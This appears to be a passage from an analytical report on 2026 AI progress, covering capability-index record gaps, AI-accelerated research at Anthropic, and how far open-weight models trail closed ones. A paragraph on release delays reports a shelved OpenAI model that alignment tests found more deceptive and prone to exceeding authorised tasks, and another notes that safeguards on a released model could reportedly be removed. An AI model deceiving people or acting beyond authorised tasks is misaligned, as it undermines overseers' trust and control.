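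The measured pace also depends on the index. Keenable averaged the gaps between 27 record-setting models listed on the site temperature2.com, five records at a time. The average fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 at the end of 2025, then rose to 28 by July 2026. On the ECI, the last five gaps of 2025 averaged 48 days.

### From July to December 2026

Epoch AI's table includes 12 models released in July 2026, and none of them set a record. Claude Opus 5 came closest, at 161.6, less than a point below Fable 5. No release in the first half of August set one either.

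Epoch AI's data ends there, so the series has to continue on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Opus 5 did set a record on that index in July, with 63 points against Fable 5's 62. Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 66 on 1 September. If Fable 5.1 would also have set the next ECI record, the gap since Fable 5 was 84 days, the longest since early 2025. Including that gap would raise the median from 52 days to 55.

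OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days later, on 3 September. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, noted that it went first to a limited set of organisations and would reach paying ChatGPT users over the following days, so a release date can be imprecise. Artificial Analysis gave it the same score as Fable 5.1, at about 40% of the cost per task. A tie doesn't count as a record, though many customers would care more about the lower price.

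The same is true of some later releases. In November, Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra second on its index, so the model did not set a record there. On 18 November the firm reported that Google's Gemini 4 Neon had scored slightly higher than Gemini 4 Carbon and cost about 17% less per task.

Epoch AI's trend line, based on records up to June, projects an ECI record of 168.8 on 3 December 2026, with a 90% range from 165.2 to 175.0. Reaching 168.8 from Fable 5's score would take about three records of average size in six months, which is close to the earlier pace.

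### Whether more releases mean faster progress

Shorter gaps between records would mean faster progress if each record added as much as before. The ECI table at first appears to show faster progress. The best score rose 12.8 points a year between o1-mini and GPT-5 Pro, and 18.2 points a year between GPT-5 Pro and Fable 5.

But GPT-5 Pro is a misleading place to divide the series because it was an unusually weak record, about two points below the trend. Dividing the series one record earlier, at GPT-5, gives almost the same rate in both periods, 14.8 and then 14.9 points a year. The average gap between records still shortens, from 66 days to 44, but the average gain per record also shrinks, from 2.7 points to 1.8.

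Epoch AI's table lists eight more Google models released between Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and mid-August 2026, but Google's best score rose by only 4.1 points in that time. Most of the eight belonged to its cheaper Flash and Flash-Lite lines.

Progress sped up earlier, around the time reasoning models arrived. In Epoch AI's data, the records set by reasoning models rise by 14 points a year, and those set by other models rise by 6. The records for other models run from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

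Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this more carefully in April, using four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several maths tests, and an index based on WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code. The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure, with score (y) as a function of time in years (t).

| Curve | Form | What it implies |
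|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | constant progress |
| Reasoning split | two independent lines | a jump and a new rate with reasoning models |
| Piecewise line | one line, or two that meet | at most one change of rate, at a date the data choose |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c ln t) | slight acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | steady acceleration |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, p > 1 | acceleration that depends on p |
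| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | growth by a constant factor |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | unlimited growth at a fixed date |

A curve with more parameters usually fits past data better, so the researchers judged the curves by their predictions. They fitted each one to the early data, measured its error on models from the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated.

Across the ECI, the time horizon and the maths index, the reasoning split predicted best. It showed a one-off jump and then a trend roughly two to three times as fast as before. Some of the accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, so the results didn't establish an exact growth rate or rule out continuing acceleration.

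WeirdML was the only measure for which a single line predicted best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. But the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a change. The other three measures rely heavily on maths and programming, the main fields for RLVR, so they are weak evidence of progress on work that is hard to grade.

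The study also corrected for changes in release frequency. If a company's models improve steadily but it starts releasing them more often, the public sees more of the steps, and a curve fitted to releases gives extra weight to the busy period. Epoch AI therefore drew a straight line between each record and the next and read off a value for every day. For example, the resulting frontier rises by about 0.06 points a day for the 49 days between GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro, whereas the best available model's score would stay flat and then jump by 3.2 points. The main conclusions were the same with and without this correction.

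A rough calculation suggests why the shorter gaps between records made so little difference. If records arrive at even intervals, the leading model is on average half an interval old, so cutting the gap from 65 days to 41 makes it about 12 days newer. At 14 points a year, the best score rises by about half a point in 12 days, compared with almost 26 points over the whole period.

The date of the change is less certain than the change itself. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated the break in the ECI to April 2024, five months before o1-preview, and the break in METR's time horizon to October 2024. Epoch AI notes that developers introduced reasoning models, began using more computing power to produce answers, and increased their use of reinforcement learning at about the same time, so the data can't separate these causes.

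### Mollick's claim about Anthropic and OpenAI

On 19 June 2026 Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, proposed release frequency as a test of whether AI helps to build AI. He argued that if it helped even in a limited way, companies should release models and products more often, and that this seemed to be happening only at Anthropic and OpenAI. Such an effect is plausible because engineers at both companies use their own coding agents to write the software that trains and tests the next model, so a better agent could shorten the next development cycle.

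SwiftAlerts made its count to check the claim and found the pattern Mollick described. It acknowledges that more money, better management or simply deciding to release more often would produce the same pattern. Google's rapid releases in the spring had already reduced the contrast, and by November Artificial Analysis was writing that Google "continues to accelerate its release cadence".

The ECI is a better test, because a company can't raise its best score by renumbering its models. The next table compares the progress of each company's best model before and after the second half of 2025.

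| Company | Earlier period | Points a year | Later period | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1-mini to GPT-5 | 14.8 | GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro | 16.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.9 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 | 22.4 |
| Anthropic, stopping before Fable 5 | Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.9 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.4 |

OpenAI's rate hardly changed, and its later rate would be lower if that period extended to July, when GPT-5.6 did not beat GPT-5.5 Pro. OpenAI released models more often, but they did not clearly improve faster. Anthropic's rate increased, though one model accounts for more than half of the increase.

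METR staff have since spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, they estimated that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

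METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but that other causes probably mattered when it began in late 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence its evaluators found most informative, so outsiders can't check this estimate. According to the evaluators, much of this evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

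Revenue growth is the most obvious rival explanation for the acceleration, because more revenue pays for more computing. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Anthropic's revenue was growing about 10-fold a year and OpenAI's 3- to 4-fold, and Anthropic's models were also the ones that began improving faster. But METR could see how much computing Anthropic used for training, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the evaluators were confident that faster growth in that computing did not explain the acceleration.

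Hiring well-known researchers is a weaker explanation. SwiftAlerts mentions that Noam Shazeer joined OpenAI and John Jumper left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in the week of Mollick's post. Both moves came too late to explain earlier releases.

In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) offered a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024. Large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning may have reached Anthropic a year later than OpenAI. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and neither company's pace has doubled again. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speedup, because agents were not good enough then.

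This fits the ECI data well, but Anthropic already had a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. It scored 7.5 points higher than its predecessor, and no second speed-up was visible until the autumn. The explanation works only if Anthropic scaled up this kind of training well after first adopting it.

Model size might also explain part of the change. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that the data also fit a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. METR argues against a jump alone, but a jump combined with a milder acceleration remains possible. In that case, the larger model size would have produced a one-time gain that the next release might not repeat.

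For AI to be the main cause, it would have to be helping researchers a great deal. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much. Progress comes partly from more computing and partly from better algorithms. If algorithms supplied a share s of the earlier growth, and growth in computing stays the same, then doubling the total requires algorithms to improve faster by a factor of

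(1 + s) / s.

This is 3 if s is a half and 2.5 if it is two-thirds. Finding better algorithms also requires computing power for experiments. In a simple model where labour and computing matter equally, labour must grow by the square of the desired speed-up. Allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up, Cotra estimates a factor of 4 to 9, then raises it to about 10 because good ideas become harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12.

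Such reports are easy to overestimate. In a discussion of an essay by METR's Thomas Kwa on Anthropic's productivity, one argument was that if researchers spend half their time on work that coding can't replace, even instant coding would at most double their output. A tenfold gain would require AI to also take over much of that other work, including choosing experiments and interpreting the results.

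METR's report makes it likely that AI is now speeding up work at Anthropic, which supports Mollick's explanation for one of the two companies. But that evidence is internal and was gathered months later. The release counts alone don't show whether the cause is AI assistance or a decision to release in smaller steps, and OpenAI's scores look more like the result of smaller steps.

### What slows releases

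The clearest case of a developer holding back a finished model is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters quoted OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

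The delay to OpenAI's strongest line was short, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. A sibling model, GPT-6.1 Sol, appears in the results of Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of AI agents on tax work, so OpenAI does not seem to have held back the whole generation. But the company said in November that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. Release counts exclude shelved models, so a longer gap between records may mean that a company chose not to release a stronger model it already had.

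The US government took Claude Fable 5 offline within days of its launch in June, according to Towards AI's *TAI #209*. The National Security Agency reportedly judged that users could remove some of the model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method for doing so had exposed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that GPT-5.5 could do the same work without any bypass. While Fable 5 was unavailable, GPT-5.5 Pro was again the best public model, though the table of records does not include this change.

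Computing shortages also limit what a company can offer. WVU's *From the AI Frontier* (2026) reports that Anthropic rationed access to Claude in the summer of 2026 because it had run out of capacity. US chip limits may lengthen the release cycles of Chinese developers. A company short of chips has to divide them between serving its current model and training the next one.

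## 2026: how far open-weight models trail the closed frontier

Published estimates of how far open-weight models trailed closed ones in 2026 range from about two to ten months. Much of that spread comes from the choice of dates, tests and definitions, and less from disagreement about how good the models are.

### Epoch AI's estimates

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of three months on its Capabilities Index (ECI). The unrounded estimate was 3.5 months, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.3. Epoch AI measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each score, then averaged those times across all scores both groups had reached. It counted statistical ties as catching up, so DeepSeek-V2, with 125 points, caught up with GPT-4, with 126, after about 14 months. There was no gap for a few weeks in the summer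 of 2024, because Llama 3.1 405B was on par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet until OpenAI released o1-mini.

In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) updated the estimate in May with a different calculation. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open model available and looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. They judged significance by resampling the benchmark results many times and recalculating all the scores each time. An open model counted as having caught up with an older closed model if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations.

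This rule resolves uncertainty in favor of open models, which makes the average lag four months instead of six. The uncertainty is greater for models with few test results. The average gap was 8 points, with a 90% range from 7 to 11.

The change from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap grew. The first figure is an average over scores since 2023 and the second an average over days in a five-month period, and four months is well inside Epoch AI's range for the first. Epoch AI also reports an average gap of seven months since 2023, but that is between Chinese and American models. It counts Meta's Llama models, which led the open field for much of that time, as American, and it includes closed Chinese models such as Qwen3-Max.

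### The lag on 3 December 2026

The most recent figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index to compare old and new models on one scale.

On 3 December the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 points, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points.

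When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, open models trailed the closed frontier by 64 days. The lag then grew by a day every day because no better open model came out. Averages over every day, like Epoch AI's May estimate, include this growth, so they give a longer lag than lists that measure it only at each release.

### Catching up with o1 and GPT-5

The scores Epoch AI published for September 2026 show that catch-up time and look-back lag can differ widely for the same pair of models.

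| | o1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | 17 December 2024 | 7 August 2025 |
| ECI (90% range) | 142.7 (140.9–143.7) | 150.0 (fixes the scale) |
| First open model to pass it | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, 25 July 2025 | Z.ai's GLM-5.1, 7 April 2026 |
| Open model's ECI (90% range) | 144.8 (142.7–147.6) | 150.9 (149.3–152.0) |
| Catch-up time | 220 days | 243 days |
| First closed model at the open model's score | o3, 16 April 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 |
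| Look-back lag | 100 days | 140 days |

The open-weight model that ended the 220-day wait scored two points higher than o1. The first closed model to score that high was o3, which came out 100 days before the open-weight model.

Both look-back lags are sensitive to small score differences. In March 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro came within 0.14 points of the score that the Qwen3 model later reached. If it had matched that score, the first lag would be 116 days. GPT-5 Pro scored 0.6 points below GLM-5.1, and treating the two as equal would raise the second lag from 140 days to 182.

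The catch-up times are uncertain too. DeepSeek's updated R1 of May 2025 scored 0.7 points below o1, and their ranges overlap. If that counts as catching up, open models took 162 days to catch up with o1. They are unlikely to have caught up with GPT-5 in much less than 243 days, because no earlier open model's range reaches 150. They may have taken slightly longer, because in the data Epoch AI used in May, GLM-5.1 scored 149.94, just below GPT-5, and the first open model to pass GPT-5 was Kimi K2.6, after 256 days.

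These counts are right only if the developers published the weights on the release date. Epoch AI's May table lists the Qwen3 model as open-weight from 25 July 2025. It dates GLM-5.1 to 7 April 2026, but the access column is blank, so it is less certain that the weights were available that day.

### Whether the gap is steady

Lambert wrote in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (February 2026) that "the ~6month gap is holding steady". Lambert argued that a new open model sets off talk of convergence every four to six months, and closed developers then move ahead again. Lambert thought a continued lag of six to nine months was the most likely outcome.

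The September scores support this view well. The table below lists R1 and every later open model that beat all earlier open ones on the ECI. Epoch AI dates Kimi K3 to 16 July, when Moonshot had announced it but not yet released the weights. The table uses 27 July instead, because Raschka's 95-day lag for the model fits a release of the weights on that date, 95 days after GPT-5.5 came out.

| Open model | Release | ECI | First closed model at that score | Look-back lag (days) | Points behind the best closed model |
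|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.7 | o1 | 34 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | 28 May 2025 | 142.0 | o1 | 162 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | 25 July 2025 | 144.8 | o3 | 100 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 29 September 2025 | 145.0 | o3 | 166 | 5.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 146.1 | o3 | 204 | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 146.5 | o3 | 229 | 6.6 |
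| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5 | 173 | 6.9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 150.9 | Gemini 3 Pro | 140 | 7.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153 | 7.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 152.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 210 | 10.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 144 | 5.2 |

Leaving out R1, the median lag is 164 days, or 5.4 months. The first five of the remaining ten average 172 days and the last five average 164, so there is no sign of a trend. A new open leader arrived about every 55 days, so on a typical day the current one is roughly four weeks old. Adding those four weeks brings the lag to a little over six months, very close to Lambert's figure.

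R1 came unusually close to the closed frontier in January 2025. Open-weight models now trail by more than they did then, but by no more than they did a few months later.

The last column is less steady. Open models trailed by 3 to 5 points for most of 2025 and by more than 10 in June 2026, when it was reasonable to think they were falling further behind. Kimi K3 then halved the gap in six weeks.

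Catch-up times are longer but support a similar conclusion. By mid-August 2026, open models had passed nine of the closed records set since o1, including o1 itself, after a median of 228 days, or seven and a half months. They had not yet matched GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March.

### One model, five lags

GLM-5.2 shows how much the choice of test matters, because several groups examined it soon after its release.

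*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures models' ability to carry out cyberattacks with two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks. The easiest suit a technically minded novice, and the hardest need an expert with more than ten years' experience. Models had five attempts at each task. In the second kind of test, a model has to plan and complete a whole attack alone on a simulated network. The main simulation, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

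On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a model from four months earlier. On The Last Ones, a longer test, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, a model from almost seven months earlier. AISI considers The Last Ones weaker evidence because it has only a few networks of this kind. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of what it's doing in a long task.

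AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released from January to September 2025, so by its tests the gap in cyber skills has narrowed. It thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its set-up to them.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, also puts the model level with Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), but rates its overall ability as similar to GPT-5.2's. On version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, yaroslavvb matches it with the much newer GPT-5.4.

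| Test | Closed model with a similar result | Days before GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 103 |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) and cyber overall (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 131 |
| Overall ability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 187 |
| The Last Ones (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 204 |
| ECI | Gemini 3 Pro | 210 |

These cyber comparisons all use models from before April 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI produced Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI had seen few jumps in cyber ability as large as theirs. Epoch AI came to a similar view of Mythos Preview after combining about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. AISI warns that its results do not predict how soon open models will repeat these jumps. Open models that trail by four months while closed models improve gradually could trail by much longer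 after a sudden jump.

### Private and public tests

In the spring of 2026, open models trailed the closed frontier by eight to ten months on eight private benchmarks, whose questions are secret, but by only four to six months on nine public ones. This difference is the strongest evidence that the usual scores overstate open models' abilities.

Those figures come from catch-up times at about 110 score thresholds, usually spaced 5 percentage points apart. The lag was shortest around the release of R1 on both sets of tests and had grown since.

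Catch-up times tend to be longer than look-back lags. For example, when Kimi K2.5 reached one level of the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2, it ended a wait of about ten months, but the model itself was less than ten months behind. Part of the difference between these figures and Raschka's three months therefore comes from how the lag is defined. Definitions don't explain the difference between the private-test and public-test figures, because both are catch-up times.

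One likely cause is training towards the tests. Training a model on published questions, or close copies of them, can raise its scores without making it much better at anything else. Epoch AI says there is some evidence that open-weight developers do this more aggressively, so the ECI may understate the gap. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, suspects that Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks because they want to be seen close behind the leaders. But Lambert also calls it naive to attribute their results to overfitting, since the models do unexpectedly well on many obscure tests.

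The private figures have weaknesses of their own, and several make the lag look longer. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a private set of very hard maths problems. To test closed models, the organisers of ARC-AGI have to send their "semi-private" questions to the developers' servers. Both could have helped closed models cross thresholds early. Closed models also appear in more test runs, which gives them more chances of an early lucky score. Many thresholds required a judgement about whether a model missing from the results would have crossed first. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of those judgements, and people overruled some of them.

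### Hosting, missing results and old tests

Sending private test questions to a Chinese developer's own service could reveal them, so testers usually rent a copy of the model from another company. Epoch AI's May table includes copies on Together and Fireworks, and AISI also used outside providers. If a provider sets the model up badly, its score falls, and the fault can be hard to notice. This would lengthen the measured lag, particularly on private tests. A tester can check for the problem by running a public test on both the rented copy and the developer's own service.

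Missing results can also make open models look worse. Epoch AI needs at least four benchmark results to give a model an ECI score. When it made its October 2025 estimate, it had too few for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and for MiniMax-M2, and its best open model with a score was still the R1 update from May. It warned that the current gap probably looked larger than it was. Later scores support this. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, which was already three months old in October, scored 2.8 points higher than that version of R1.

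Tests also go out of date. Lambert estimates that the subjects people care about change every 12 to 18 months, from chat and simple maths after ChatGPT to complex coding and work by agents in 2026. An index built from today's hard tests gives old models very low, closely bunched scores, so a small difference in score can move a matching date by many months. On the Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb's lags shrink from 9.8 months for DeepSeek-V3 to between 2 and 3.5 months in 2026. The ECI, which also uses older and easier tests, shows no such narrowing.

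The two indexes can also disagree about new models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026, has the shortest lag in yaroslavvb's data. It matched Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was then 2.2 months old. On the ECI, GPT-5 was the first closed model to reach V4 Pro's score, 260 days earlier. Even at the top of V4 Pro's error range the lag would be 157 days, so uncertainty about its score can't account for the difference between the indexes, which measure different things.

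### Kimi K3

Kimi K3 is the strongest evidence for a short gap. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Those models were between one and seven weeks old. Artificial Analysis ranked it third, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It came first in WebDev Arena, where people compare web pages built by models, and tied for first with Fable 5 on KernelBench, which tests whether a model can write fast code for AI chips.

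For a programmer choosing a model in the summer of 2026, open models were hardly behind closed ones. Artificial Analysis ranks models on economically useful tasks, and scaling01's essay accepts that these rankings match users' experience well, although it concludes that Chinese models have not caught up overall.

Scores rarely match exactly, so scaling01 compares several ways of placing Kimi K3 in time. Counting from the next closed model above it gives a low figure and counting from the next one below gives a high one. A third option is to interpolate. If the open model came out on date D with score S, and the closed models on either side came out on dates T₁ and T₂ with scores S₁ and S₂, the lag is

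D − T₁ − (T₂ − T₁) × (S − S₁) / (S₂ − S₁).

Kimi K3 scores 157.3 on the ECI, almost halfway between GPT-5.3 Codex (156.2, 5 February) and GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6, 5 March). The closed frontier reached K3's score on 18 February by the formula's estimate, 148 days before Moonshot's announcement.

| Scale | Method | Kimi K3's lag (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | next closed model above, to the announcement | 37 |
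| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | distance between fitted trend lines | about 88 |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | next closed model above, to the weights | 95 |
| ECI | next closed model above, to the announcement | 133 |
| ECI | next closed model above, to the weights | 144 |
| ECI | interpolation, to the announcement | 148 |
| ECI | next closed model below, to the announcement | 161 |
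| ECI, early score | distance between fitted trend lines | about 185 |

The estimated lag varies by weeks depending on the method and by months depending on the index. Error in Kimi K3's score matters just as much. Its 90% range on the ECI is 154.7 to 159.7. The lag to the release of the weights would be 95 days at the top of that range, the same as Raschka's figure, and 228 days at the bottom.

scaling01 prefers the ECI because agents and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and because that index takes no account of how hard each test is. Moonshot's 35 tests have gaps too. They include nothing on cybersecurity or very long documents, and no demanding maths. On FrontierMath, which Epoch AI ran itself, Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model. The Decoder reports that it also trailed the leading American models by a wide margin in government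 tests of cyber ability.

thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, puts the model at least four months behind, with a median guess of six, and suspects that it does better on benchmarks than in practice. Moonshot ran its tests at maximum effort, typically with many more tokens than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol use on similar ones. thezvi also makes the point that "the months are denser now", meaning that a lag of a given length covers more progress than it used to.

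Kimi K3 was therefore close behind on coding and further behind on private maths problems and cyberattacks. Either training towards popular tests or a real strength in coding could explain the results so far. Lambert had predicted such a strength in February, before Kimi K3 existed. Lambert expected open models to stay close only in coding, because public code is plentiful and programs can check the answers.

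### Models that companies have not released

All these estimates compare release dates, and a company may have had its model for some time before releasing it. Raschka notes that closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and Edwards and Emberson list this as a reason why their estimate may be too low. If a closed developer finished its model x days before release and an open developer finished its own y days before release, then

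lag in development = lag in release dates + x − y.

Waiting to release finished models lengthens the true lag only if closed developers wait longer than open ones, which they probably do. scaling01 thinks more thorough safety testing by American companies could add about a month. But Moonshot also seems to have waited eleven days between announcing Kimi K3 and publishing its weights, and may have finished the model well before that.

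The best documented case of internal use before release is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff could use from 24 February 2026, 42 days before its limited launch on 7 April. scaling01 estimates its ECI at 161 (range 158 to 166) by converting a score from Anthropic's own version of the index. If the February version was already that good, a closed developer had passed Kimi K3's level nine days before OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, and Kimi K3's look-back lag would grow from 144 days to 153.

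That change is small because unreleased models affect the look-back lag only if they were the first to reach the open model's score. They have a larger effect on the score gap between the open model and the best model. In late February, Anthropic may have had a model that was almost four points better than the one Moonshot published five months later.

Release dates are the right dates to use for someone who wants to download a model, but they give at best a lower limit on how far one group of developers is ahead of another, or on how long defenders have to prepare before attackers get a capability.

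### A test that could settle it

The most useful measurement would be a set of private tests, covering several kinds of work, run on every leading open or closed model as soon as it comes out. Testers would need to give each model the same token or cost limit and check that rented copies of open models work properly. They would also need to add new questions every year while keeping enough old ones to compare scores across years.

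Testing Kimi K3 on private coding tasks would distinguish between the two explanations for its public scores. If it stays within two or three months of closed models on tasks it can't have been trained on, its coding ability is real and the short estimates of the lag are right for coding. If its lag doubles, training towards the tests explains a good part of its public scores.

Results in new subjects would test Lambert's view against the more pessimistic one. Closed developers are now moving into accounting, law and healthcare, where data is harder to get than public code, and Lambert expects open models to struggle there. If open models trail by five or six months in those fields too, the gap is steady. A lag of a year would suggest that the familiar tests cover the subjects where open models are strongest.

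Such a test would not have to be very large. At 14 ECI points a year, a three-month lag and an eight-month lag differ by about 6 points. On a test as steep as ARC-AGI and of suitable difficulty, 6 ECI points is the difference between scoring about 36% and about 64%. With 100 questions, the standard error of the difference between two models' scores is about 7 percentage points, so the two cases would be easy to tell apart. Covering enough subjects would be harder, since any one model can be unusually good or bad at a single test.

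Dating unreleased models would require developers to publish when each model first reached its final scores internally, because no test can show this. Anthropic partly did so when it gave the date on which its staff could first use Mythos Preview.

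## 2026: what keeps followers close, and who gains

Since o1, open-weight developers have typically needed seven or eight months to match a record set by a closed model, despite having far less money and computing power than the American leaders. They keep up partly because methods spread and training gets cheaper. US officials also blame the use of American chips in foreign data centres and the distillation of American models, which Chinese officials call normal practice. These causes are hard to separate because a company that distils well needs fewer chips.

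### Methods that spread

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a cycle in which a closed developer finds something that works and jumps ahead, then rivals figure out what it did and copy it. The team tested models from three periods and concluded that the time an open model took to match the period's first closed one halved from each period to the next. For reasoning models it was 8.5 months, from o1-preview to the R1 update of May 2025. For agents it was 4.8 months (Claude Opus 4.5 to Kimi K2.6) or 6 months (GPT-5.2 to GLM-5.2).

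Three periods are weak evidence of a trend, and the trend depends on which release the count starts from. R1 had already passed o1-preview on the ECI in January 2025. If the May update should be compared with the full o1, released in December 2024, the gap was under six months and has hardly changed since. The gap did not halve on the ECI either, where it took 220 days to pass o1 and 243 to pass GPT-5.

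DeepSeek matched o1-preview before anyone had published a working recipe, so publication can't explain the first catch-up. DeepSeek knew only that long reasoning worked and that it involved reinforcement learning. Followers also didn't catch up any faster once R1's recipe was public. Publication does clearly save effort, since readers can adopt the DAPO team's fixes and avoid repeating DeepSeek's failures with tree search.

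Lambert thinks Chinese companies gain more from this than American ones because they openly build on each other's work, while people in Silicon Valley share technical secrets in conversations with friends at other companies. But even the open developers keep a lot back. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe.

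### Why a follower needs less computing

Suppose the first company to reach some score used 100 units of computing to train its model. A year later, researchers have found better ways to filter the training text or represent word order, so the same score takes fewer units. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the ratio of the old amount to the new one the compute efficiency gain. With a gain of 4, a follower needs 25 units, and 100 units go as far as 400 did before. The follower also avoids many of the failed experiments that came before the successful run, which the 100 units don't include.

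Estimates of the yearly gain vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, compares three low ones. Epoch AI once estimated that the computing needed for a given result halves every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about 4 times. Gundlach and colleagues got about 3 times after restricting the comparison to open models and removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The later analysis in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives about 6 times.

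*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the highest figure. It uses Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and fits a line for each score level to show how quickly the compute needed to reach it fell. A weighted average of the slopes gives a 60-fold reduction per year, but the weights are subjective and the median is only 16-fold. The paper forecasts a reduction of about 20-fold over the following year.

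Better training explains only part of the drop in computing needed to reach a given score. Later models may score well because their developers trained them towards the tests, or because test questions leaked into the data. Reasoning models also do more of their computing when they answer, which the training total leaves out. If a model learned from a stronger one, the total also leaves out the computing used to train the stronger model.

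With a yearly gain of g, a follower who starts t years later needs g^(−t) of the original computing. A follower with a fraction f of the leader's original computing, growing by a factor r each year, reaches the leader's old score after

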